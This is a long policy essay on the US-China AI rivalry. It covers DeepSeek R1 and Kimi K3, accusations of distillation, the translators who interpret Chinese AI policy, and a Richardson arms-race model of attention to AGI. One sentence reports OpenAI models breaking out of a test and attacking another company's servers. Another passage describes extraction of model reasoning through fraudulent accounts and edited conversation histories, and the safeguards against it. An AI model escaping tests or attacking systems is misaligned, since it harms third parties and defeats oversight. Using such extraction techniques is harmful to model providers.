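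The Chinese plan was only one cause of this. The pandemic had left American car factories short of chips, and Washington was already restricting Huawei. Still, the commission is the clearest case of a Chinese AI plan shaping American proposals, although a binding rule came five years after the plan.

### What R1 did and what it cost

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. Anyone could download R1 for free, and DeepSeek's own service charged less than a twentieth of OpenAI's price. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek was funded entirely by its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer.

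DeepSeek also explained its method. It gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check and rewarded the model for solving them. An early version learned to reason at length this way without human examples of reasoning.

Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million. The figure came from DeepSeek's report on V3, the general-purpose model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the final training run and not the earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries, the price of the chips, and the step from V3 to R1, which DeepSeek later put at only $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. Although the figure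 was a fair price for one training run, it was a very poor guide to the cost of building a rival to OpenAI.

A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Many shareholders feared that good AI would need far fewer chips than they had expected. That day President Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries". He also said that a cheaper way of making AI would be good, but people quote that remark less often.

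### Washington's response to R1

On 29 January Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had stolen American technology and got around the chip controls. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI and American investment in it. In February Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed removing DeepSeek from government devices, which the Navy and several states had already begun to do.

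In March, OpenAI's letter to the White House cited DeepSeek as a sign that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". A House subcommittee held a hearing on the company in April. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party then put the American lead at about three months, rather than the usual estimate of 18. The three-month estimate has some basis, since DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after the first version of OpenAI's o1, but OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor by then. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought DeepSeek's V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older.

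The most important response was the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip, which lasted only from April to August. Officials had reportedly begun discussing it within days of the market fall. But the idea went back to the Biden administration, so R1 probably turned an existing proposal into policy.

### DeepSeek in Beijing

DeepSeek quickly became a national success story in China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and then Xi Jinping. Local governments, hospitals and state-owned telecoms operators installed its models, and ChinaTalk reported DeepSeek features in products ranging from WeChat, China's main messaging app, to air conditioners. In March officials announced a venture fund that they expected to raise about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. State-led funds also invested in DeepSeek's rival Z.ai.

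American alarm can't explain Liang's meeting with Li, but it may well have helped bring about his later meeting with Xi. Liang met Li on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before American shares fell, so Li's staff must have invited him because of the company's earlier work. By the time Xi met Liang and other business leaders on 17 February, Chinese newspapers had had three weeks to report that a company from Hangzhou had caused American shares to fall.

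Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek released R1. Both companies said their models matched o1, but k1.5 got far less attention in both China and the United States, which suggests that quality alone does not explain R1's reception. The comparison is rough because Moonshot did not let people download k1.5, and a good free model would have spread through Chinese offices even if American investors had not reacted to it. R1's quality and openness probably explain most of its adoption, while American alarm made Chinese leaders want to appear with DeepSeek.

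It is less clear that this fame changed what the state wanted from AI. ChinaTalk points out that the best seats at Xi's meeting went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who leads the Party's science and technology commission, said China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition". But Gao Wen, a scientist who had once briefed Xi on AI, sounded more like an American hawk. In the *People's Daily* that February, he described a transition from weak AI to strong AI and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition".

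The most lasting effect may have been on China's confidence. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that since the "DeepSeek moment" China has regarded its own models as internationally competitive. That belief would give its government more reason to promote them abroad, and by 2026 their spread was alarming Congress.

### Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2

Moonshot also drew attention in July 2026, when users of Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences, put its new Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 tied with Sol in the site's broader text ranking and was much cheaper. But Max Weinbach, an analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, thought that another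 OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better and cheaper than K3.

The Wire China counted Z.ai's GLM 5.2 as part of the same shock, but the White House directed its anger at Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, accused the company of copying Fable. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who had said in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, was by then an under secretary of state and also alleged theft.

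DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and that Beijing called such threats "technological bullying". But the White House also defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and said small-scale or authorised copying was a normal part of AI development.

### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

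Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about secretly distilling a competitor's models. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this within days of the market fall in January 2025, and the House select committee later judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had done so. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

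The government took up the complaint in April, three months before K3. Kratsios signed a memo accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation and promising to help American companies stop it (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would allow sanctions. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports tough action but concedes that neither the memo nor the bill had yet imposed any penalties.

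Researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence for its claims about K3 (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, pointed out that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and Moonshot had launched K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

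Xia's dates are good evidence against the claim that Moonshot made K3 out of Fable, but weaker evidence against the general accusation. Companies do the longest part of training first and then refine the model on a much smaller set of examples, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers at the end, or answers from older Claude models before that. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which the dates don't rebut.

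Just Security acknowledges that the public record, which comes largely from the companies making the accusations, doesn't show how much any Chinese laboratory depends on distillation. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, because Chinese laboratories also publish real innovations. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and money. She compared distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests.

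Some better evidence appeared that autumn. In October Anthropic announced new safeguards, including limits on suspicious accounts and on users' ability to edit a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. Anthropic said the safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90 to 99 percent (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In late November a person familiar with Z.ai said such safeguards had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

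If that anonymous source is right, Z.ai was relying on American models to some extent. Losing access to their answers seems to have slowed the company, but it still released GLM-5.4 that week. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model a quarter of the planned size of GLM-5.5 and said that a better design made up for the smaller size.

### The same models, opposite conclusions about chips

DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 with weaker chips, which convinced some Americans that the chip controls had failed. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, made a similar argument about K3, telling DW that the controls had forced Chinese laboratories to be "more creative and efficient". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wanted America to embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it (The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*).

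Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from R1, arguing that companies would spend the savings from cheaper training on even better models, so the country with more chips would still come out ahead. Liang had given this argument some support in 2024, when he said that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

In July 2026 Anthropic again called for tighter controls, saying that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported this within about a day of K3's launch, so Anthropic probably had the argument ready before then. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, had already called distillation a way around the chip controls. Nvidia and Anthropic each took a position that suited its business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells models that compete with Moonshot's.

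Supporters of tighter controls could also cite either a small American lead or a large one to make their case. In 2025 the House select committee warned that China was only three months behind. In the committee's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*, chairman John Moolenaar said that China was trying to steal models "because it is behind us in the race for AI". The two statements are consistent, but it is hard to imagine a Chinese model that would have led him to want looser controls. Opponents can likewise say that a strong Chinese model shows the controls have failed and that a weak one shows they were unnecessary.

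Settling the argument would require knowing what Chinese laboratories could have done with more chips. The Business Times' sources say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This is fairly good evidence that chips limit Moonshot's pace.

### Why so much alarm produced so little law

Congress responded to K3 mostly with bills. In August two senators introduced four, on subjects including export controls and tracking China's AI capabilities (IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026)). In September lawmakers advanced another, to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). In October Gottheimer and a colleague proposed keeping Chinese models out of the federal government. But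 by mid-October, Zhou found, the administration had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

The November rule on renting chips abroad hurt Chinese laboratories, but it followed the Megaspeed scandal. K3 may have contributed to it. In July Kratsios had said that Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, one of the five countries for which the rule adds licence requirements. However, BIS justified the rule by citing advances in cloud computing and named no Chinese model in its announcement. Tang (2026) also notes, in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, that the House's bill on remote access dated from 2025, a year before K3.

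Chips are easier for Washington to restrict. The Commerce Department already has the power to control exports of American chips, but a Chinese model that anyone can download isn't an American export. Many American companies also like Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, and the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on an earlier version of Kimi. Trump had a diplomatic reason for restraint as well, because he was preparing to meet Xi for the third time that year.

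K3 drew the most political attention, but a later Z.ai model was more worrying. British and American government testers found in July that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other frontier models. In September an American developer reported that the Z.ai model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cited this finding in a joint report with the select committee in November. The developer competes with Z.ai, but the government's standards agency also called the Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber operations.

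None of these American reactions required the Chinese state to be racing to AGI. People who already wanted to build AGI founded DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023, before Aschenbrenner's essays. R1 and K3 could have alarmed Americans just as much if Beijing had ignored every American speech about AGI. The spiral's fourth step can therefore happen without the second or third.

The two House committees tied Chinese AI models to the Chinese state. They cited the State Council's instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. Their chairmen wrote that America was racing to build "Super Intelligence" while Beijing used "stolen intelligence" to close the gap. Yet the dangers they described were cheap software, cyberattacks and dependence on Chinese suppliers, all of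 which a government could pursue without wanting AGI.

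## Who translates and explains Chinese AI policy to Americans

When two House committees warned about Chinese AI models in November 2026, they quoted the State Council in English. Few members of Congress or senior American officials read Chinese, so they rely on others to find Chinese documents, translate them and explain how much they matter. A small number of academics, newsletter writers and government analysts do most of this work for AI policy.

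### The translators and who pays them

The US government has translated foreign broadcasts and newspapers since 1941, when it set up what became the Foreign Broadcast Information Service. The CIA now runs that service's successor, and the public lost access to most of the translations at the end of 2013. The Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute still publishes translations of Chinese military texts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has its own analysts who read Chinese, but congressional staff also rely heavily on outsiders' work.

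DigiChina, which began at the think tank New America in 2017 and later moved to Stanford, translates Chinese laws and plans in full and publishes comments from specialists, who often disagree. Jeffrey Ding, now a political scientist at George Washington University, mostly translates writing by Chinese journalists, researchers and companies in his newsletter, ChinAI. All its articles are free, but he asks readers who can afford it to pay.

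CSET has had much more money, opening in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research arm. CSET has always written for officials, and its translators publish Chinese government plans in full, including many that newspapers wouldn't print.

Jordan Schneider's ChinaTalk publishes translations, opinion and guest essays, and seeks sponsors. Geopolitechs, a smaller newsletter, published the Davos transcript in which Gong Ke explained why "AI Plus" left out AGI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes cooperation on AI safety, publishes an English newsletter about Chinese safety research and policy. Someone who read only that newsletter would probably overestimate how much time Chinese officials spend on safety.

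Funders mainly influence which texts people look for. Open Philanthropy has also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Qian was a fellow while writing about Chinese ideas of AGI. A foundation worried about AGI has good reason to fund research into Chinese views of it, and a committee set up to study threats from the Communist Party has good reason to look for them. Chinese officials probably write far more documents like provincial plans for hospital software, but neither funder nor committee has much reason to translate those.

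### Which texts, and which parts of them

An accurate translation can still mislead if the translator picks an unusual passage. In June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, a magazine from the publisher of the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed an essay in which Yang Jianlei wrote that China had to seize its opportunity in AI by drawing on its "new whole-nation system" and "extraordinary measures". That sounds a lot like a Manhattan Project. But Yang also wrote that AI was a tool and not a separate mind, that people panicked about machines replacing humans because they didn't understand the technology, and that China's advantage lay in putting AI to practical use. American readers could get opposite impressions of the essay depending on which passages were translated.

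David Cowhig, a retired American diplomat, makes his own preferences unusually clear. In September 2026 three researchers at Anthropic warned that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. The American outlet Axios reported the warning, the *Global Times* reported on the Axios story, and Cowhig translated the Chinese report into English three days after the Axios story appeared. In his introduction to the translation, *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) guessed that people treat AI as an intelligence because the mathematics is too hard for most of them. Two weeks later, introducing a list of Chinese texts on AI, he called talk of doomsday "a distraction". His readers can take these views into account when they look at what he has chosen, whereas readers of a committee report seldom learn what the staff left out.

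### Who is speaking for China

Americans often take a statement from one Chinese source as the position of the whole state. The word "Beijing" makes this mistake easier because it can mean either the national government or the city, and in 2023 the city announced its own AGI programme. An accurate headline about that programme could still lead most readers to think the national government had announced it.

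Companies cause similar confusion. In October 2025 NBC News published a story headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence", to which CSET researcher Helen Toner contributed. According to CSET's online notice about it, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), the story examined Alibaba's embrace of AGI and superintelligence. Alibaba is very large, but its chief executive doesn't set national policy.

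Professors can also seem more powerful than they are. In December 2020 Fox News broadcast a subtitled clip of Di Dongsheng, of Renmin University, boasting about China's old friends on Wall Street, and President Trump shared it. The newsletter Sinification was more careful when it translated one of Di's essays. *China's AI Strategy* takes its subtitle from Mao's slogan about encircling the cities from the countryside, and argues that America's AI bubble will burst. The newsletter's introduction presents this as Di's own view and says that the leadership seems to prefer practical uses of AI. But it also offers an interpretation of its own, that Xi Jinping has a "messianic belief" that AI can fix all of China's problems.

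In 1999 two Chinese air force colonels, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, published a book on war in an age of globalisation. Its Chinese subtitle described it as the ideas of two air force officers. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated it under the title *Unrestricted Warfare*. In 2002 a commercial publisher reissued the translation with a new subtitle, *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, which misrepresented the two officers' ideas as a national plan.

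### Slogans, targets and plans

Chinese leaders like slogans, and foreigners can easily read plans into them. In July 2026 Xi compared AI to a horse that should run both fast and steadily, in a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. An American could take this to mean a race. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website explained that running fast meant mastering the core technologies and using AI in factories and services. The firmest commitments in the commentary were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

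Xi also likes to invoke "two bombs, one satellite", Mao's programme to build nuclear weapons and put a satellite in orbit. In early 2025 ChinaTalk found that Xi had spoken of it only in general terms and had not applied it to AGI, though the phrase suggests a crash programme more strongly.

China's 2017 AI plan set a target of one trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, for the size of the core AI industry. Many American commentators wrongly reported this as the amount the Chinese government intended to spend on AI. They could have checked DigiChina's translation, which had been online since August 2017. In 2019 two CSET researchers, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, estimated that the government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. The $150 billion figure kept circulating anyway, perhaps because it was useful to people asking Congress for money.

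Sometimes the problem is the wording. Deng Xiaoping advised China to practise 韬光养晦 (*taoguang yanghui*), which many Chinese scholars explain as keeping a low profile. From 2002 the Pentagon's reports on China translated it as "hide our capabilities and bide our time". The English suggests that China is waiting to strike, but the Chinese leaves open what comes after the waiting. Chinese scholars complained about the translation, although some Chinese publishers had used nearly the same one. A translator who turns 通用人工智能 into "AGI" without a note likewise settles a question that the Chinese text leaves open.

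### One word in *Qiushi*

The most important recent dispute about wording concerns *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), an article by Qing Yuan published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee. One sentence says that in the course of 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*), AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

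智能 means intelligence. 爆发 is the usual word for the outbreak of a war or the eruption of a volcano, while the explosion of a bomb is 爆炸 (*baozha*). In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good used "intelligence explosion" for the runaway progress he expected from what people now call recursive self-improvement. Chinese writers translate his term as either 智能爆炸 or 智能爆发, so "intelligence explosion" is a reasonable translation of the phrase in *Qiushi*.

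But 爆发 can also mean a boom. In June, Yang used it to describe the rapid rise of deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and that rise did not involve machines designing machines. Qing Yuan could have used the word in this looser sense, meaning only that AI might become dangerous while it was improving very quickly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) gave "intelligence explosion" as the first translation but added that some Chinese readers understood the phrase as "intelligence burst".

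The rest of the article gives the stronger reading some support. Two paragraphs into the discussion of risks, Qing Yuan had already described advanced AI agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution, with abilities that existing tests could not easily predict. A writer thinking of an ordinary boom in AI products would have had little reason to say this. But Qing Yuan never defines 智能爆发, describes an AI designing its successor, or mentions AGI or superintelligence. "Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation if the translator adds a note. Without one, an American who knows Good's theory will assume Qing Yuan endorses all of it.

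The phrase about threatening human survival is clear in Chinese, so the choice of translation matters less than whose opinion the sentence expresses. Qing Yuan quotes Xi's Shanghai speech at length, but the sentence about 智能爆发 is outside the quotation marks. Xinhua said in its commentary on the speech that countries should take AI's risks seriously and keep AI under control, but did not mention human survival. A headline saying that Xi had warned of an intelligence explosion would therefore be wrong, whichever translation it used.

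Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. jacquesthibs also noted that some might read it as the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Both points seem right. *Qiushi*'s editors would not knowingly print an opinion that the leadership rejected, so the article shows that a Party writer can now say this in public, but not that any ministry has to act on it.

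A similar sentence had appeared in July, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked another company's servers. Zhong Yan wrote on *Qiushi*'s website that Elon Musk thought AI might threaten human survival, and contrasted him with the sceptic Yann LeCun. By November, Qing Yuan had given the same warning in the printed journal without attributing it to a foreigner. A translator might conclude from the November article alone that the Party had suddenly changed its mind, or from Yang's essay alone that it had no such fear. Eleven days after the *Qiushi* article, Cowhig posted an item on the limits of AI "intelligence" and Marxist philosophy, which gave his readers yet another impression.

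### Listening for American words

The choice of English words is only part of the problem. Chinese laboratories can automate AI research without using American terms for it, and their researchers have little reason to use them. Qian warns that Western analysts who look for those terms may conclude that no such work is happening.

The result can be complacency. Qian quotes Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, saying in December 2025, "Thank god right now the PRC……doesn't strike me as being that AGI-pilled." According to Qian, many people who followed the competition used to feel this way. Some thought it gave the United States time to extend its lead, and others hoped safety research would catch up in the meantime. If they were wrong about Chinese laboratories, both groups had less time than they thought.

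The same analysts can also overreact when a familiar word does appear. Qian thinks it is a mistake to judge how hard China is pushing by mentions of AGI in policy documents or speeches. By this reasoning, the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan should not have alarmed anyone who had been following the laboratories, and its absence would not have been very reassuring.

The warning needs a limit, however, because if silence about AGI is compatible with racing to build it, a determined hawk could dismiss every Chinese document that doesn't mention it. Qian sensibly suggests watching what laboratories can do, but their capabilities don't show what the state wants. The state's budgets and its use of scarce chips are much better evidence of its aims than the words it uses.

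The vocabulary of Chinese AI companies is also changing. By November 2026, jacquesthibs had reported that Chinese laboratory leaders spoke openly about recursive self-improvement. Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now took AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Qian had described some of this work months earlier, so an analyst who noticed only the new words might wrongly think that the companies had just started it.

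### What reaches American officials

Translators have an audience in Washington. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan in its final report. Ding testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2019 and to the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2023. But being cited or invited to testify doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind. Ding told the Review Commission that Americans were overestimating China's AI capabilities. In 2024, with a largely different membership, the Review Commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

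Other witnesses make larger claims about China than any translated document can support. Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told the House select committee in June 2025 that America was in two AI races with China, one for commercial dominance and one to superintelligence. Chinese plans leave little doubt about the commercial race, but the claim about superintelligence depends on what Chinese leaders privately think about it, which most of the committee's members could not have checked.

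Politicians also use translations that suit them even after specialists have objected. In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence attacked China's "Social Credit Score" and quoted an official Chinese document to show how harsh it would be. The quotation was genuine, but no single national score existed. Journalists had treated a government plan to punish fraud and unpaid debts, local trials, and a private company's credit rating as one system. Jeremy Daum, a Yale researcher who runs the website China Law Translate, had been explaining this since 2017. His corrections persuaded specialists and, eventually, much of the technology press, but American politicians still often cited the score as a warning.

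Corrections seem to spread most easily among people who already check sources. The caution about translating 智能爆发 as "intelligence explosion" reached LessWrong within five days of the *Qiushi* article. A senator is much more likely to hear that the Communist Party has warned of an intelligence explosion, or that China is spending $150 billion on AI, than to hear either claim corrected, because the claims fit into one sentence each and the corrections take longer to explain.

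### Do translators calm the rivalry or feed it?

Many translators see themselves as a calming influence, with some reason. ChinaTalk published the debate that the sceptic won, DigiChina published Costigan's doubts about the word "AGI", and Ding has argued for years that Americans exaggerate China's strength. A hawkish reader who knew only the headlines would learn from each of them that the Chinese state is less interested in AGI than American speeches suggest.

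But the same work supplies alarmed Americans with evidence. Members of the DigiChina team that translated the 2017 plan disagreed about it within weeks. Rogier Creemers played it down, while Elsa Kania co-wrote the CNAS article that accused China of copying America's plan. Both had translated the same text, so better Chinese would not have settled the disagreement. Eric Schmidt could quote the plan's deadlines to a Washington audience that November partly because the translators had made them easy to find.

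If the translators had stayed silent, things would probably have been worse. Schmidt and other advocates would still have heard of the plan, because China announced it publicly, and their audiences would have found it harder to check what they said. AI models can now translate a Chinese document in seconds, so an official no longer needs a specialist to learn roughly what it says. The official still needs someone to explain that a document comes from a city government, or that a trillion yuan is a target for an industry and not a budget. Easy translation may even make such misreadings more common, as more people quote Chinese texts without knowing who wrote them.

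Translators probably have less influence on the rivalry than either view implies. Washington reacted most strongly to DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which Americans could try for themselves in English. Investors had just lost hundreds of billions of dollars, and a careful translator's note on 通用人工智能 (usually translated as "artificial general intelligence") could do little to calm them.

Their work may have had a clearer effect in China. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that studies by CSET and other American think tanks, based on public Chinese sources, had led the Chinese authorities to restrict foreign access to the country's databases. Beijing had reason to worry, because American officials could use such research to decide which companies to sanction. But the restrictions make it harder for careful analysts to show that an alarming Chinese text is unusual.

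## How the reaction could be measured

American and Chinese officials clearly follow each other's work on AI, but it is much harder to tell how strongly either side reacts. If the reactions are strong enough, each one provokes a larger one; otherwise they die away. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out how strong they must be to escalate. He began writing equations for the causes of war during the First World War, as Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*.

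### Richardson's equations

Call American attention to AGI x and Chinese attention y. The unit could be mentions of AGI per thousand pages of official documents, for example, with time t in years. With attention in place of weapons, Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are how fast American and Chinese attention are rising. The constant k measures how strongly American attention responds to Chinese attention, and l measures how strongly Chinese attention responds to American attention. The constants a and b measure how quickly attention fades in America and China when nothing renews it. Richardson thought of this as fatigue from the expense of weapons, but officials also tire of a subject or get busy with another. The terms g and h, which Richardson called grievances, stand for everything else that draws American and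 Chinese attention to AGI, such as new models, hopes of economic growth and scientists looking for money.

Attention stops changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

If both countries' attention fades and neither reacts negatively to the other, attention settles at these levels only when ab > kl. To see why, suppose that Americans permanently give AGI one more unit of attention. Chinese attention eventually rises by l/b, and American attention then rises by k/a times that amount. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies the increase by kl/(ab). When ab > kl, this number is below one, so each increase is smaller than the last.

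The numbers in the following example are illustrative, not estimates. In every row, a = b = 0.5 and h = 1.

| Case | k | l | g | American attention (x) | Chinese attention (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country reacts | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both react | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Both react, and Americans find a new reason to care | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 8.125 | 6.875 |
| Only America reacts | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 2 |
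| Only America reacts, and Americans find a new reason to care | 0.3 | 0 | 2 | 5.2 | 2 |
| Both react strongly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

When both countries react moderately, attention settles at 5 in each, compared with 2 when neither reacts. A spiral can therefore more than double both countries' attention without making it grow indefinitely.

Suppose American politicians find a new reason of their own to talk about AGI, which raises g from 1 to 2. That alone would add 2 units to American attention. China responds with 1.2 units, America responds to that with 0.72, and the responses keep shrinking until American attention has risen by 3.125 units in total and Chinese attention by 1.875. But if China doesn't react at all (l = 0), Chinese attention stays at 2 whatever the Americans do.

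American alarm over DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 leaves little doubt that k is above zero. The dispute is therefore about l.

In the last row, kl is 0.36 and ab is 0.25. If both countries' attention starts at 2, it reaches about 23 after ten years and 79 after twenty. This growth couldn't continue forever, because leaders have limited time. Richardson suggested that runaway growth in weapons could lead to war, and Smith adds that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy instead. Runaway attention would presumably stop once AGI had displaced most other business, but by then the two governments might have committed a great deal of money.

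The equations leave out a lot. Richardson himself said they described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They also allow only one balance point. Smith cites an argument that military technologies with increasing returns, where each advance makes the next more valuable, can have several. AGI might be such a technology if recursive self-improvement works. Attention to AGI could then stay low in both countries for years until a single event pushed it to a high level, and an estimate of l from those years would be much too low.

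### Telling a reaction from a coincidence

Suppose a researcher finds that attention has risen from 2 to 5 in both countries. The countries may have started reacting to each other, with k = l = 0.3, or ChatGPT may have raised g and h from 1 to 2.5 while neither country reacted to the other. Both explanations produce the same attention levels, so the levels alone can't distinguish them.

Smith calls this an identification problem, and it affected Richardson's own test. Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and he took this as support for his equations. But spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third party.

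The simplest way to measure attention is to count words, as CSET did in *Mainframes* for American talk of an AI race. The obvious phrase to count in Chinese documents is 通用人工智能, but it can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so someone would have to judge the meaning of each use. The phrase also appears too rarely in the most important documents to show a trend.

An event study instead tests whether Chinese attention rose suddenly above its earlier trend after an American statement that Chinese officials did not expect. Economists often run event studies on share prices, as in the work on Chinese chip suppliers, because prices respond within minutes. The *People's Daily* might respond within days, but a national plan can take years to write. An event study could therefore detect a change in attention but miss a change in priority.

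Events suitable for measuring the reaction are also scarce. Even the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AGI, a striking proposal that involved no new technology, is hard to use. The commission published it on 19 November 2024 and DeepSeek released a preview of R1 the next day, so a rise in Chinese articles about AGI that week could have been a response to either.

Researchers can also predict Chinese attention from its own past, then test whether adding past American attention improves the predictions. Economists call this a test for Granger causality, which isn't causation in the usual sense. In *Military Expenditure and Granger Causality*, Dunne and Smith (2010) point out that weather forecasts help to predict the weather without causing it. The reaction can even come first, if Chinese planners expect an American AGI programme and prepare for it before it starts.

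Dunne and Smith warn that the results depend heavily on which years and variables are included, and on how many previous years the equation uses to predict each year. A small sample can make a result look more certain than it is, while using more previous years makes a real effect harder to detect. Annual figures from 2017 to 2026 would provide only ten observations. If the equation used the two previous years of both series, the researcher would have to estimate five numbers from eight observations. Monthly figures would provide more observations for newspaper articles, but not for five-year plans.

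Budgets are a more relevant measure because they show how much priority a government gives AGI. But China publishes no figure for spending on AGI, and its military research is secret. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that people could measure earlier arms races by counting battleships or missiles. He argues that AI has so many competing statistics that someone could support any story by choosing cleverly among them.

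Scheduled government documents can also look like reactions. A Chinese five-year plan was due in March 2026 regardless of what Americans had said about AGI, and any plan written that year would have covered AI at length.

### Three days in July 2025

The White House published *Winning the Race* on 23 July 2025, and China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days later. Davutoğlu's *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* says the close timing "is no coincidence" but gives no evidence.

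The two governments' schedules are enough to explain why their plans came out so close together. A presidential order in January had given American officials 180 days to write their plan, so it was due on 22 July. China released its plan at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened on 26 July.

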